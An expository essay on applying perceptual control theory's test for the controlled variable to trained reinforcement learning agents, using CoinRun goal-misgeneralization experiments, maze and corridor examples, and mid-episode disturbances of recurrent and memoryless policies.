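# Disturbing reinforcement learning agents mid-episode to find out what they restore

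## What the test asks of a trained agent

The test for the controlled variable is a procedure for finding out what a system's behaviour is for. An experimenter picks a quantity that the system may be holding steady, pushes on it from outside, and watches whether the system's actions cancel the push. The test comes from perceptual control theory, a school of psychology that grew out of the control engineer William T. Powers's work in the 1950s and treats purposeful behaviour in people and animals as a kind of control. The subject does not have to be alive. A program that has learned to run through a maze may be steering by the object it was rewarded for reaching, steering by the place where that object used to be, or just repeating a route. These behaviours can look the same from outside, but a well-chosen push can tell them apart.

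### Agents, episodes and games

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a program called the agent. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, then its surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over an episode, which is one run of a task from start to end. Training produces a policy, the rule that turns the agent's observations and any memory it has into its next action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. A memoryless policy, such as a plain feedforward network, uses only the current observation. A recurrent policy carries an internal state from one step to the next, so the same observation can lead to different actions at different times. Once training stops, the network's weights stay fixed, whatever reward the agent receives.

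Researchers often study such agents in small artificial worlds. A gridworld is a board of cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. In the Monster Gridworld from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the agent gains a point for each apple it collects, loses one when a monster runs into it, and can pick up shields for protection. Mazes add walls, so the agent can rarely go straight to an object. Procgen is a suite of arcade-like games whose levels are generated by a program. The agent sees pixels and meets a wide range of layouts, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) points out that it cannot do well there by memorizing a few trajectories. Procgen is therefore a better place to look for goals than a single fixed maze, though its varied layouts do not show which goal the agent has learned.

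### The steps of the test

In a household thermostat, for example, the controlled variable is room temperature, the quantity the thermostat returns to a particular state by varying its actions. That state, say 68°F, is the reference state. Cold air from outside is a disturbance, a change that would shift the temperature if the thermostat did nothing.

In *Doing Research on Purpose*, Marken (2014) sets out the test in five steps, which he takes from the psychologist Philip Runkel. The version below rearranges them slightly and adds one check.

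1. Name a variable that the system may be controlling, as a measurable quantity if possible.
2. Predict what a disturbance would do to that variable if the system were not controlling it.
3. Apply the disturbance.
4. Measure what happens and compare it with the prediction. If the two agree, the variable is not under control.
5. Check that the system can sense the variable and has some means of affecting it.
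6. Repeat, with other disturbances if the candidate has survived and with another candidate if it has not.

The added step is a check on sensing and acting. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* quotes it from a summary by Mansell and Huddy, who ask the experimenter to establish what information reaches a participant's senses and how the participant can control it.

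Roachford (2023), in *Ensoul*, uses the example of opening a window on a chilly day to test a thermostat. Without control, the room should cool towards the temperature outside. Instead it cools a little, the heating comes on, and the temperature climbs back. If the heating has no fuel, the room stays cold, but that failure wouldn't show what the thermostat is set up to control, which is why the fifth step matters. Even here, the thermostat could be controlling either the temperature of the room or the temperature at its sensor. If a warm lamp is put beside it, the room will grow cold while the air at the sensor stays at 68°F. The thermostat therefore controls the temperature at its sensor, and it controls the temperature of the room only as long as the two match.

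"Less effect than predicted" can be made exact. Marken writes the loop as two equations. The system's output depends on its error, *q*ₒ = *o*(*r* − *p*), where *r* is the reference value, *p* is the system's reading of the controlled variable, and the function *o* turns error into action. The variable itself depends on output and disturbance together: *q*ᵢ = *g*(*q*ₒ) + *h*(*d*). Take the simplest case, in which the reading is accurate, the output is *G* times the error, and output and disturbance just add. Then *q*ᵢ = *G*(*r* − *q*ᵢ) + *d*, which rearranges to

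*q*ᵢ = (*Gr* + *d*) / (1 + *G*).

With *G* = 0 there is no control, and a disturbance of ten degrees moves the variable by ten degrees. With *G* = 99 the same disturbance moves it by a tenth of a degree, and the variable stays close to *r*. Control can therefore be stronger or weaker, and to measure it an experimenter needs to compare the disturbance's actual effect with the effect it would have without control. A real thermostat switches on and off instead of scaling its output, but the same comparison applies.

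Candidates sometimes fail the test. According to one theory, a fielder catches a fly ball by running so that the ball's path across his field of view stays straight. Marken describes how Shaffer and colleagues tested this in 2004 by throwing Frisbees, whose flight is irregular enough to bend that path unless the catcher straightens it. Video from each catch showed bent paths, so the catchers were not controlling straightness. The researchers went back to step one with a new guess, a path made of several straight pieces.

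A failure of this kind rules out only the variable that was tested. The agent may be controlling something nobody has thought to disturb. A pass is also provisional, because the agent may be controlling a different variable that changes along with the tested one.

### Two variables behind one behaviour

Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, describe a set of cursor-tracking experiments that Powers published in 1978. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor in some state, for instance at a fixed place on a screen, while a computer added random disturbances. The joystick movements correlated strongly with the disturbance but only weakly with the cursor's position. When control is good, the hand cancels most of the disturbance, so the cursor hardly moves and its position has little variation to correlate with anything. Powers could infer a participant's goal from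 these correlations without asking.

In Marken's pursuit-tracking task, a target moves up and down, and the participant uses a mouse to move a cursor some way to the side of it. The instruction is to keep the two level. Even with this simple instruction, the participant could be controlling either the vertical distance between target and cursor, *t* − *c*, or the angle of the line that joins them, arctan[(*t* − *c*)/*s*], where *s* is the horizontal gap. Both are zero when target and cursor are level, and every movement of the target disturbs both, so an observer can't tell which one the participant controls by watching them do the task well or by moving the target.

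Changing the horizontal gap *s* can distinguish angle from distance, because it affects the angle but not the vertical distance. But the participant can't close that gap, so there is no recovery to observe. When manipulation alone can't settle the matter, Marken simulates a controller for each candidate and checks which one performs more like the person. When the vertical error is small, the angle is roughly (*t* − *c*)/*s*, so doubling the gap halves the angle that a given error produces. An angle controller should therefore get worse as the gap widens, while a distance controller should not. Two people each did ten one-minute trials at five different gaps, and both got worse as the gap widened. The squared correlation with their performance was 0.99 for the angle model and 0.51 for the distance model.

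The distance model could match the overall scores with the added assumption that people judge distance more coarsely across a wide gap, but this required a separate adjustment for each gap. Even then, it predicted the moment-to-moment cursor movements less well than the angle model did. Two participants is a very small sample, but "keeps the cursor on the target" was plainly too coarse a description to test, and descriptions of trained agents are usually about that coarse.

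### From cursors to mazes

Suppose an agent has learned to run through mazes to a piece of cheese. One candidate for the variable it restores is its distance to the cheese, with zero as the reference state. The experimenter should count this distance in steps along open corridors, because the agent can't pass through walls. Another candidate is its position on the map, with a particular corner as the reference state. If the cheese was in that corner throughout training, as in one of the mazes that Langosco and colleagues built, every successful episode brought both variables to their reference states together, just as distance and angle reached zero together on the screen.

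In some games, the controlled variable could be a count instead of a place. Langosco and colleagues adapted a Procgen game so that the agent earns reward for opening chests and uses up a key on each one. The controlled variable could be the number of keys the agent holds, which an experimenter would disturb by taking a key away. But an agent that picks up every key in sight has no fixed number at which it stops, so a better variable may be the number of keys still lying in the maze, with a reference state of zero.

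A thermostat runs continuously, but a maze agent's episode may end as soon as the agent arrives. In many of these games, therefore, the experimenter never sees the agent hold a variable at its reference state and has to disturb the approach instead. The prediction for the uncontrolled case is then where the agent would end up if it carried on as though it had not been disturbed.

The check on sensing and acting also applies to trained agents, with a few complications. A memoryless policy cannot control a quantity that is missing from its current observation. For example, if the screen does not show how many keys the agent holds, an agent with such a policy cannot detect the loss of one. A recurrent policy might detect it, because it can keep a count. If every route to the cheese is blocked, the agent will fail to reach it regardless of what it controls.

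Observing that the agent gets to the cheese is not enough, because reaching a goal is, in Marken's words, "a necessary but not a sufficient basis" for calling behaviour intentional. In his demonstration, three cars appear to follow a red car around a screen, and the viewer can move the red car off its path with the mouse. One of the cars then turns to stay behind it, while the other two continue on their old course, which had only happened to coincide with the red car's. Before the disturbance, the viewer could not have identified the real follower by watching. Marken traces the principle to William James, who compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. A card in the way stops the filings, but Romeo finds a way round the wall.

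When an agent reaches the cheese in one undisturbed episode, an observer cannot tell why, as with the three cars before anyone touches the mouse. The agent may be closing the distance to the cheese, heading for the corner, or following an open-loop policy, which is a fixed sequence of moves that doesn't depend on what the agent observes. A hundred more episodes in the same maze would not distinguish these possibilities if the cheese never moved.

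### Goal misgeneralization and capability failure

Researchers distinguish two ways a trained agent can fail when conditions change. In goal misgeneralization, the agent competently pursues a goal other than the one that earned reward in training. In capability failure, it no longer behaves competently and so pursues no goal well.

Shah and colleagues show both in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in a certain order by copying an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a capability failure. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that always took the wrong order, it still steered past the obstacles, but it followed its new partner and collected repeated penalties. It had learned to follow its partner, which had been a good proxy, meaning a feature that accompanied reward in training but may not accompany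 it later.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization formally by comparing two probabilities of the path τ that an agent takes. The first, *p*_agt(τ), is the path's probability under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward function. The second, *p*_dev(τ), is its probability under a mixture of devices, which are policies that optimize nothing in particular. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new conditions is low and *p*_agt(τ) exceeds *p*_dev(τ) on average. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still be capable of the intended goal in the new conditions; otherwise they count the case as a capability failure. They also say that their definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or want to pursue it. The test for the controlled variable does not require this either, since a thermostat passes it.

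Langosco and colleagues designed these experiments to demonstrate several kinds of goal misgeneralization and distinguish them from capability failures, not to test for the controlled variable. For that purpose they thought it enough to show that a plausible proxy exists. They ran follow-up experiments to choose between two explanations of how their best-known agent behaves in the Procgen game CoinRun, but their formal definition does not require that choice. A path that suits several reward functions equally well raises *p*_agt(τ) without showing which of them the agent pursues. The experiments do include something the test needs, a change that separates the proxy from the intended goal. When the partner took a new path and the agent followed, a fixed route could no longer credibly explain the agent's behavior. The designs lack a named variable, a prediction of how far the change would move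 it if the agent did not control it, and a measurement of how much of that effect the agent cancelled.

A brief literature search found no study that applies the test by name to a trained deep reinforcement learning agent. Roachford states that the protocol is the same for natural and artificial systems, but his worked example is the thermostat and he reports no experiment on a trained agent. *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games* (2021) applies perceptual control theory to video games, but its control architecture plays without training, so there is no learned policy to test. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) comes closest in method. It freezes the policies of 21 trained agents that drive a simulated running robot, then disturbs the agents partway through a run, after an undisturbed baseline period. However, it measures how predictable the stream of states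 and actions remains, and does not identify a quantity that the agents restore.

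## Stating rival predictions before disturbing anything

The best-known case of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a game in the Procgen suite. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, a character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

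Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels of this game and then moved the coin. In every training level, the coin was near the end wall at the far right. An agent that had learned to seek the coin, the wall or the far right would have earned its reward by much the same route, so nobody could tell from its training record which one it was seeking. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2022) is the published version of this work and adds further experiments.

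### Three candidates and two disturbances

Before moving anything, an experimenter should write down what each candidate implies, which depends on what the agent can see. According to *Procgen Benchmark*, the suite's documentation, the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel picture that by default is centred on the character and doesn't show the full level. The CoinRun agent has a memoryless policy and sees one frame at a time, so it can't head for a coin that is off the screen or go back for one that has scrolled out of view.

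Until the coin or the wall appears, even a perfect coin seeker needs some fallback, and the one that paid off in training was to go right. The candidates therefore agree about most of each level. Their predictions differ only where the coin or the wall is in view:

| What the agent seeks | If the coin lies mid-level | If the agent can walk through the end wall, and the coin lies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
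| The coin | Goes to the coin once it is in view, turning back if necessary | Does the same; the wall makes no difference |
| The end wall | Passes the coin unless it is in the way, then stays at the wall | Stops at the wall, or returns to it after overshooting |
| The far right | Passes the coin unless it is in the way, then presses against the wall | Walks through the wall and keeps going |

Moving the coin distinguishes the coin from the other two candidates, but it can't distinguish the wall from the far right. It was the only CoinRun disturbance in the 2021 version, where Koch and colleagues describe the agent's proxy as reaching the far right end of the level in one place and as "move right" in another. Both descriptions fit everything they had observed. Their predictions differ only in the last column of the table.

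The coin has to lie elsewhere in that column because touching it ends the level. If it stayed beside the wall, the level would end before the experimenter could see what the agent does once it reaches the wall. With the coin out of the way, the agent may have hundreds of steps left after reaching the wall in which to stay, leave or turn back.

Writing the table first also makes it harder to interpret the result too generously. An agent that jumps about near the end wall could be taken as having arrived, looking for the coin, or still trying to go right. These readings predict different behavior when the agent can pass through the wall, and an experimenter who has written down those predictions can't simply pick the reading they prefer after seeing the result.

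### Moving the coin

When Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level. It still avoided enemies and obstacles, so this was not a capability failure. But it did pick up some coins, so for step two of the test the experimenter needs to estimate how many coins an agent would collect if it were not seeking them.

An agent can collect the coin in a large share of levels without responding to it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) wrote a program for *CoinRun* that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. It collected a randomly placed coin in 55.50% of levels, so a success rate of about half is not enough to show that an agent has a weakened preference for coins.

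To estimate how often the trained agent picks up the coin by accident, Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible and recorded whether the agent's path still met it. An agent that ignores coins should miss a visible coin exactly as often as an invisible one. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often, so the coin may still have some influence on where it goes.

Shah and colleagues made the same comparison on their own CoinRun agents and got a different result. Averaged over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes, the agents earned nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible. Shah and colleagues took this to mean that the agents picked up the coin by accident. Their agents had a recurrent policy and learned by a different algorithm, so the two results could both be right if one training set-up leaves a weak response to the coin and another leaves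 none.

Armstrong and colleagues' own trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, 3.63 percentage points more than their random program. This is a second but much weaker hint of pull. The random program runs into monsters and gets stuck, and the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding both, which is how Armstrong and colleagues explain it. A baseline should differ from the agent only in the response under test. The invisible coin meets this standard because the same policy plays both versions with the same skill.

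They also show one level in which the trained agent reaches the right wall and keeps jumping against it, with the coin on the screen behind it. A second agent, which they had trained further to treat the coin as its goal, turned back on the same level and collected the coin, so recovery was possible. This counts against a strong pull toward the coin in the first agent, though it is a single level, chosen to showcase a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. Ordinary CoinRun training also gives an agent little reason to practise turning left.

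The agent may not even register the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun, then trained helper policies to decide at each step whether to let an expert agent take over. A helper that received the raw image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper that received only the first agent's internal features called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. This second helper seemed to respond to ledges instead of the coin.

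Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin. If that is right, the coin does not influence their agent's actions, because the policy computes them from those features. The agent would also fail the check on sensing, even though the coin is in its observation, because the trained network discards it. But the inference is indirect. Many of the coins in the helpers' training levels lay on ledges, so the second helper could do well by detecting ledges and may not have needed a faint trace of the coin.

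A memoryless policy can be tested more directly and with less effort. The experimenter collects frames in which the coin lies a little off the agent's likely path, erases the coin from a copy of each, and compares the policy's probabilities for its 15 possible actions with and without the coin. If the coin's presence consistently shifted probability towards actions that lead to its side, that would be pull. If erasing the coin changed nothing on any frame, the coin could not be affecting the agent's behaviour in situations like those.

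This comparison would show whether the coin influences single actions, but it would not show a recovery. To test for recovery, the experimenter should put the coin where an agent moving right would rarely reach it, for example on a ledge above the character or just behind it, and then count how often the agent detours to it when it is visible and when it is invisible. Procgen can save and restore a game's state, so both versions can start from the same moment of the same level.

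### Random coins in training

The agent's indifference to the coin seems easy to reduce through training. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, then tested them all with the coin always placed at random. They counted deaths and stalls separately from episodes in which the agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level. Randomizing the coin in just 2% of training levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, cut the rate of these misses by roughly two-thirds. Deaths and stalls became more common, which may account for part of the fall, because an agent that dies early can't run past the coin to the end.

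Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere in it. In the training levels, an agent that just goes to the wall will sometimes miss the coin, and those occasional misses were apparently enough to make going for the coin the better strategy to learn.

These agents are a positive control, a case where the effect should appear and does. They play the same game from the same kind of picture and go to the coin, so the original agent's failure to do so can't be because the coin is too small to see or too hard to reach. Two agents with the same architecture and almost the same training levels can also give opposite results when the coin moves, so an experimenter has to repeat the test for each training run rather than generalize about "the CoinRun agent".

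### Letting the agent through the wall

The coin is largely ruled out as the agent's goal, which leaves the end wall and the far right. To distinguish between these, Langosco and colleagues first examined the agent's value network. They had used an actor-critic method, which trains two networks on top of shared visual layers. The policy, or actor, picks the actions. The value network, or critic, estimates how much reward is still to come, and the training algorithm uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. When the trained agent plays, only the policy determines its moves.

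They ran 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels through the value network, some with a visible coin and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also computed which pixels affected the estimate most. The end wall's pixels had at least as much effect as the coin's, though they say the coin might still matter somewhat.

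If we inferred the agent's goal from its value network, we would conclude that the agent seeks the wall. In a level with a permeable end wall, if the policy steered towards whatever the value network rates highest, the agent would stay at the wall or come back to it after passing through.

The agent did neither. It reached the permeable wall in 114 cases and walked through it every time, so exceptions could make up a few per cent of cases at most. In a typical episode, the value estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept moving right. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy pursues a "move right" proxy while the value network assigns high value to the wall, and they call the policy's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

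This disagreement makes sense given how the two networks were trained. The value network was trained to forecast reward, and in training the sight of the end wall reliably meant that a coin was only a few steps away. The policy was trained to get there, and pressing right was enough. Training never included a wall without a coin beside it, or anything on the far side of a wall, so nothing made the two networks agree on such cases.

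The value network's estimates are therefore weak evidence of what the agent controls. They can help identify candidate variables, and here they yielded a good one, but which variable the agent restores depends on its actions. Identifying that variable requires a disturbance that reaches the policy.

The permeable wall only partly rules out the wall as a goal. It shows that the agent does not hold its distance to the wall at zero. But training levels ended when the agent touched the coin, so no agent had to learn to stop. A policy that steers towards the wall while the wall is ahead, and defaults to going right once past it, would also have walked through all 114 times.

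Another observation leaves this possibility open. Trinh and colleagues measured the uncertainty in their agent's choice of action at each step, and found that it was high most often at the far right wall and rarely at the misplaced coin. If the policy ignored walls and only pressed right, there would be no obvious reason for its uncertainty to rise at the wall. But several button combinations move the character right, and against a solid wall it hardly matters which one the agent uses.

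A disturbance that places a wall somewhere other than to the right, before the agent reaches the end of the level, would settle whether the agent steers by the wall or just goes right. The experimenter could put a copy of the end wall above the character or to its left, within view, and leave open ground to the right. The agent should turn towards the copy if it steers by the wall, and leave it behind if it just goes right. Agents trained with randomly placed coins could show whether an agent can make that kind of turn when it has a target.

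### A direction has no reference state

The conclusion that the agent moves right, if it holds up, is an odd result for this test because it doesn't specify a reference state. An agent can return to a place, such as the top right corner in the maze experiments, but no amount of moving right counts as arriving. The two CoinRun disturbances changed the agent's distance to the coin and its relation to the wall, and the agent restored neither. The experiments have ruled out candidates for what the agent restores, but they haven't shown that it restores anything.

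A little arithmetic shows how a direction and a reference state come apart. Let an agent start at position *x*₀ on flat ground and move right at *v* cells per step, and let the experimenter push it back by *d* cells along the way. If the agent only moves right, its position after *T* steps is

*x*(*T*) = *x*₀ + *vT* − *d*.

If an agent is pushed back *d* cells and does nothing to cancel the push, it stays *d* cells behind where it would have been, however long the run lasts. An agent that moves at *v* cells per step towards a reference position *r* and holds there arrives *d*/*v* steps late, then stands exactly where it would have been without the push.

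This difference is hard to see in an ordinary CoinRun level because a solid wall stops both agents. If the second agent's reference value lies at the wall, both end up there whether or not anyone has pushed them. The agent that only moves right then seems to restore its position, when it has only been stopped by the wall. The permeable wall therefore has a use beyond the one Langosco and colleagues made of it. If the wall no longer stops the agent and there is a long stretch of ground behind it, an experimenter can push the agent back and see whether the lag ever disappears.

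The agent could still be controlling another variable, such as speed, that produces steady rightward movement as a side effect. A car's cruise control, for example, holds speed at a reference value while the car's position keeps increasing. Speed is an unlikely candidate for the CoinRun agent, though. According to *Procgen Benchmark*, an earlier release of the game painted the character's velocity onto the screen, but the current version does not, so a memoryless policy that sees a single frame can infer little about speed beyond what the drawing of the character reveals. Shah and colleagues' recurrent agents could in principle infer their speed from successive frames, so speed remains a candidate for them. Slowing the character down, for instance by shortening each step, would test this. An agent that controls its speed should change its actions to make up the loss, if the game gives it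 any way to go faster.

The agent might also have a reference position so far to the right that no level contains it. It would then always be short of its reference and go right, as an agent with only a direction would. A longer level can reveal a reference position if the agent eventually stops, but if it doesn't stop, a more distant one remains possible. An experimenter can drop this candidate because it makes no separate prediction about any level the agent can play.

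A reinforcement learning researcher may object that this is the wrong requirement. In that field a goal is usually something to maximize, and "get as far right as possible" is a good objective even though it has no stopping point. Koch and colleagues attribute an objective to a system when describing it as pursuing that objective helps predict its behaviour. The CoinRun agent plainly meets that standard, since it clears gaps and dodges enemies while moving right through levels it has never seen.

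The objection is partly fair, but it leaves a distinction that matters for predicting the agent. An agent that gets as far right as it can will go left when the only way forward starts on the left, while an agent that has learned to press right and jump when something is in the way will stay at the obstacle. Both fit the result at the permeable wall, where the agent could always go right. The first is like William James's Romeo, who goes around the wall, and the second is like the filings that stay pressed against the card.

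To tell them apart, the experimenter can block the passage ahead of the agent and leave a way round that begins a few steps back, within the frame the agent sees. The experimenter then measures how much of its rightward position the agent recovers, compared with an open level. If the agent takes the detour, it is doing more than pressing one button out of habit. If it stays at the barrier, the result is harder to interpret, because an agent that rarely had to go left in training may be unable to do so for any purpose. The experimenter should therefore give the same barrier to an agent trained with randomly placed coins, with the coin visible on the far side. If that agent finds the way round and the original one doesn't, the screen showed enough to get past the barrier, and "presses right" describes the original agent better than "seeks the far right".

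## Choosing the moment: before the episode or during it

In the CoinRun experiments, as in most studies of goal misgeneralization, the researchers changed the level before the agent took its first step, so the agent met the moved coin as part of a new level. This is a reset-time change. The classic test disturbs a system that is already acting, as when someone opens a window while the heating is on. The equivalent for an agent is a mid-episode change, made after it has started to act. Whether the two kinds of change give the same result depends on what the agent carries over from one step to the next.

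### Agents without memory

Let *s* be the complete state of the game: the layout, the position of every object, and the speed of anything that moves. A memoryless policy picks action *a* with probability π(*a* | *o*(*s*)), where *o*(*s*) is what the agent observes in that state. The game then moves to its next state with a probability *P* that depends only on the current state and the action. Suppose that at step *t* the experimenter moves the cheese, which turns the state into *s*′. The probability that the agent now takes action *a*ₜ, lands in state *s*ₜ₊₁, takes action *a*ₜ₊₁, and so on, is

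π(*a*ₜ | *o*(*s*′)) × *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*′, *a*ₜ) × π(*a*ₜ₊₁ | *o*(*s*ₜ₊₁)) × *P*(*s*ₜ₊₂ | *s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁) × …

No term in this product refers to anything before step *t*. If the experimenter starts a fresh episode in *s*′ instead, every term is the same, so the agent has the same probability of taking any given path. A policy that draws its actions at random takes different paths on different runs, so the experimenter has to compare frequencies over many runs. The fresh episode also needs to have the same number of steps remaining. A CoinRun agent disturbed at step 600 has 400 steps to recover, while a full episode would give it 1,000.

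The CoinRun and maze agents of Langosco and colleagues had no memory, so starting a new episode in the right state would have revealed anything about them that a mid-episode change could. In practice, the two procedures rarely produce the same states, because a change made at reset leaves the agent at its usual starting point, often far from the object, while a mid-episode change happens wherever the agent has moved by then.

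The timing of a disturbance affects which states the agent is tested in, which can make a large difference to its score even when the policy is the same. For example, a maze agent might go to the moved cheese 90% of the time when the cheese is within five steps, and 10% of the time when it is farther away. If the cheese is that close in 20% of the reset-time trials, the agent reaches it in 26% of them. If it is that close in 70% of the mid-episode trials, the agent reaches it in 66%. An experimenter who compares the two should match the states first, or at least report results separately for near and far cheese.

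Some states rarely arise when the experimenter changes the environment only at reset. If the coin lies on flat ground in the character's path, the character runs into it and the level ends, so the experimenter never sees what the agent does when the coin is just behind the character. The experimenter can produce that state by placing the coin there mid-episode or by starting a new episode from that state. If the policy is memoryless, the experimenter can use whichever method is easier to program.

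### What carries the past forward

After a mid-episode change, a recurrent policy's behaviour depends on both *s*′ and *h*ₜ, the memory it has built up by step *t*. A fresh episode in *s*′ starts with the blank memory *h*₀. Moving the coin halfway through a level could therefore affect a recurrent agent differently from moving it before the level starts. The two are equivalent again if the experimenter copies *h*ₜ into the fresh episode, because the game state and the memory together determine everything that follows.

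An agent without a recurrent network can still have some memory. Many agents receive a stack of recent frames, say the last four, so that they can see how things are moving. For three steps after a mid-episode change, a four-frame stack still contains frames from before the change. If the change moved the cheese in a maze, the cheese seems to jump between two frames, something the agent may never have seen in training. A wrong turn in those three steps can put the agent on a different path for the rest of the episode.

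A step counter in the observation causes a different problem, because it lets a feedforward network follow an open-loop policy, such as going right on steps 1 to 5 and left on steps 6 to 12 regardless of what else it observes. If the experimenter moves the cheese at step 6, this agent still goes left, but it goes right if a new episode starts from the same position with the counter at 1. An experimenter who had called the agent memoryless and skipped the mid-episode trial could mistake the change of direction for a response to the cheese.

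A recurrent agent can learn where the cheese is in two ways. If the cheese was in the same corner throughout training, the network's weights may favour that corner in every episode. If it was somewhere new each time, the agent can only know its location from what it has seen since the episode began. Changing the environment at reset tests only the first kind of knowledge.

### Returning to where the cheese was

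In one example, a recurrent agent starts at cell 4 of a corridor of 16 cells, numbered 0 to 15. It always observes its own position, but it sees objects only within two cells, so at the start it can see the cheese at cell 2. The cheese earns no reward until the agent has stepped on a switch at cell 9. The trained agent goes right five cells to the switch, then left seven to the cheese.

Now the experimenter moves the cheese to cell 15 while the agent is on the switch. From there the agent sees only cells 7 to 11, so its observation doesn't change. It turns left and heads for cell 2, away from the cheese.

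The agent may still have been after the cheese. A control system acts on its reading of a variable, and the agent's reading of its distance to the cheese comes from memory. That reading is still seven cells, although the cheese is now six cells away in the other direction. Because the reading hasn't changed, the action hasn't either, as with the thermostat beside the warm lamp.

The walk back doesn't show that the agent seeks cheese either, because an agent that seeks cell 2 or repeats a fixed sequence of moves would also go left. The experimenter therefore can't use the first five steps after the switch to tell these explanations apart. Their predictions start to differ at cell 4, where the agent can see that cell 2 is empty, so scoring should begin there.

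To separate the candidates further, the experimenter can vary what the agent remembers and what it sees:

| What the agent does | Cheese moved to cell 15, memory kept | Cheese moved to cell 15, memory cleared | Cheese moved to cell 11, in view, memory kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the cheese | Goes left until it sees that cell 2 is empty, then searches | Searches from cell 9 | Goes right to the cheese |
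| Seeks cell 2 | Goes to cell 2 | Goes to cell 2 | Goes to cell 2 |
| Repeats a fixed sequence | Goes to cell 2 | Starts the sequence again and ends at cell 7 | Goes to cell 2 |

Clearing the memory means setting *h* back to its initial value and leaving the game unchanged. If the agent still goes to cell 2, the location must come from its weights or from something in view, not from having seen the cheese earlier in the episode. The agent could still be seeking cheese, because if the cheese was always at cell 2 in training, going there first is a sensible guess when no cheese is in view. The visible change in the last column is a better test of what the agent seeks, because a cheese-seeking agent wouldn't have to guess there.

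Clearing the memory removes more than the cheese's location. The agent may also lose any record of having pressed the switch, so the switch should look different once pressed. The experimenter should also clear the memory in some trials where the cheese stays put, to measure the effect of clearing alone.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) reports an experiment much like this one. The researchers trained recurrent agents in mazes of 11 by 11 cells. Each agent saw only a 5 by 5 window around itself. It earned one reward for visiting a subgoal and another for reaching its preferred object out of four. When an agent stepped on the subgoal, the four objects had a one-in-ten chance of instantly swapping places.

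The researchers wanted to know whether a second network observing these agents could learn to predict behaviour based on outdated information. They modelled one trial on the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, in which somebody moves an object while its owner is away and a child says where the owner will look. They steered each agent past its preferred object to the subgoal, then measured how much swapping the objects' positions reduced the probability that the agent would turn back. The probability dropped sharply when the preferred object's old location was within two cells, where the agent could see it. When the old location was farther away, the swap made no difference.

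The result for unseen swaps follows from the design, because an agent with the same observation and the same memory must have the same action probabilities. The design did not determine what the agents did afterwards, and over longer runs they corrected their course even after swaps they had not seen. But swaps had also occurred in training, so these agents had reason to learn how to search for a missing object. An agent trained in a world where nothing moves may seek cheese just as reliably but not know what to do at an empty cell. If it gets stuck there, the experimenter has found a gap in its abilities and can't infer much about its goal.

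Agents did not always react immediately, even to changes they could see. In one case, an agent's preferred object appeared directly above it, and the probability of moving up rose only a little on the next step. One step later the policy shifted strongly, and the agent almost always went back to the object. Agents with a 3 by 3 window reacted faster to swaps right beside them, perhaps because a single step could take the object out of view. Scoring only the first action would have made the agents with wider views look less responsive, so the scoring has to allow for a delay.

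An experimenter can try to read an agent's memory to check whether the agent registered a disturbance. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, the researchers added an output to some agents and trained it to report where each object was. The reported locations changed after a swap the agent could see, but not after one it could not. The policy drew on the same memory as these reports but did not use the reports themselves, so they show what information was available to the agent but not which parts of it affected its actions.

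### A robot hand with its memory cleared

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) measured how an agent with memory responds to mid-episode changes. They trained a recurrent policy to manipulate a cube in a robot hand. The policy receives a target orientation for the cube and a noisy estimate of how far the cube is from it, so there is little doubt that it should bring the cube's orientation to the target. When it succeeds, it gets a new target and continues.

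They ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the policy had to flip the cube to a new orientation 50 times. After the 10th flip and again after the 30th, they either cleared the policy's memory, changed the physics of the simulation while leaving the memory alone, or disabled a random joint in the hand. Without any disturbance, the first flip was the slowest. The average then fell by about 1.6 seconds to roughly 4 seconds per flip, which the team attributes to the policy learning about the physics of its particular trial and storing this in memory.

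Clearing the memory made the next flips slower, although nothing in the simulation had changed, so a cleared-memory test needs trials in which the goal does not change. The delay was much smaller than at the start of a trial, when the memory was also blank. Akkaya and colleagues attribute this to the cube's position, which was random at the start but well placed in the hand after ten flips. A fresh start and a mid-episode change can therefore give different results even when the agent's memory is the same, because they test the agent in different states.

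When the team changed the physics and left the memory intact, the flips also slowed, and failures rose more than when it cleared the memory. The team suggests that the policy kept using actions suited to the old physics. That is plausible, but the two conditions differ in more than memory, since only one changed the physics. Changing the physics and clearing the memory at the same time would show how much of the harm came from outdated memory.

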